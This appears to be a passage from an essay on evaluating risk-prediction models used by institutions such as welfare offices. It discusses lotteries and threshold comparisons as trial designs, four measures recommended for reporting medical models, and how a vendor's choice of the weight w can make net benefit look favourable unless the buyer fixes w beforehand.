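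Some trials would be wrong, such as one that jailed people at random. Withholding a score of unknown value from half the cases is easier to defend, because nobody yet knows which half is better off. If a programme has too few places, a lottery among people with nearly equal scores is fair to them and shows whether the programme helps. American researchers evaluated compulsory job-search services for unemployed people in this way. Where a lottery is unacceptable, an institution that applies a strict threshold can compare people just above it with people just below, though the result applies only to people near the threshold.

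The last objection is that a longer list of tests gives developers more results to choose from. Van Calster and colleagues examined 32 measures for medical models and consider four things essential to report: the AUC, a calibration plot, net benefit across a range of thresholds, and a plot of the risks given to people with and without the outcome. A fixed list makes it harder to leave out a bad result, but it doesn't determine who chooses w. The vendor of the model that flagged 150 people could choose a w that gives a net benefit of 0.061 and truthfully advertise that figure to a welfare office whose own w gives −0.010. The office can prevent this by setting w and the groups to compare before it sees any results.
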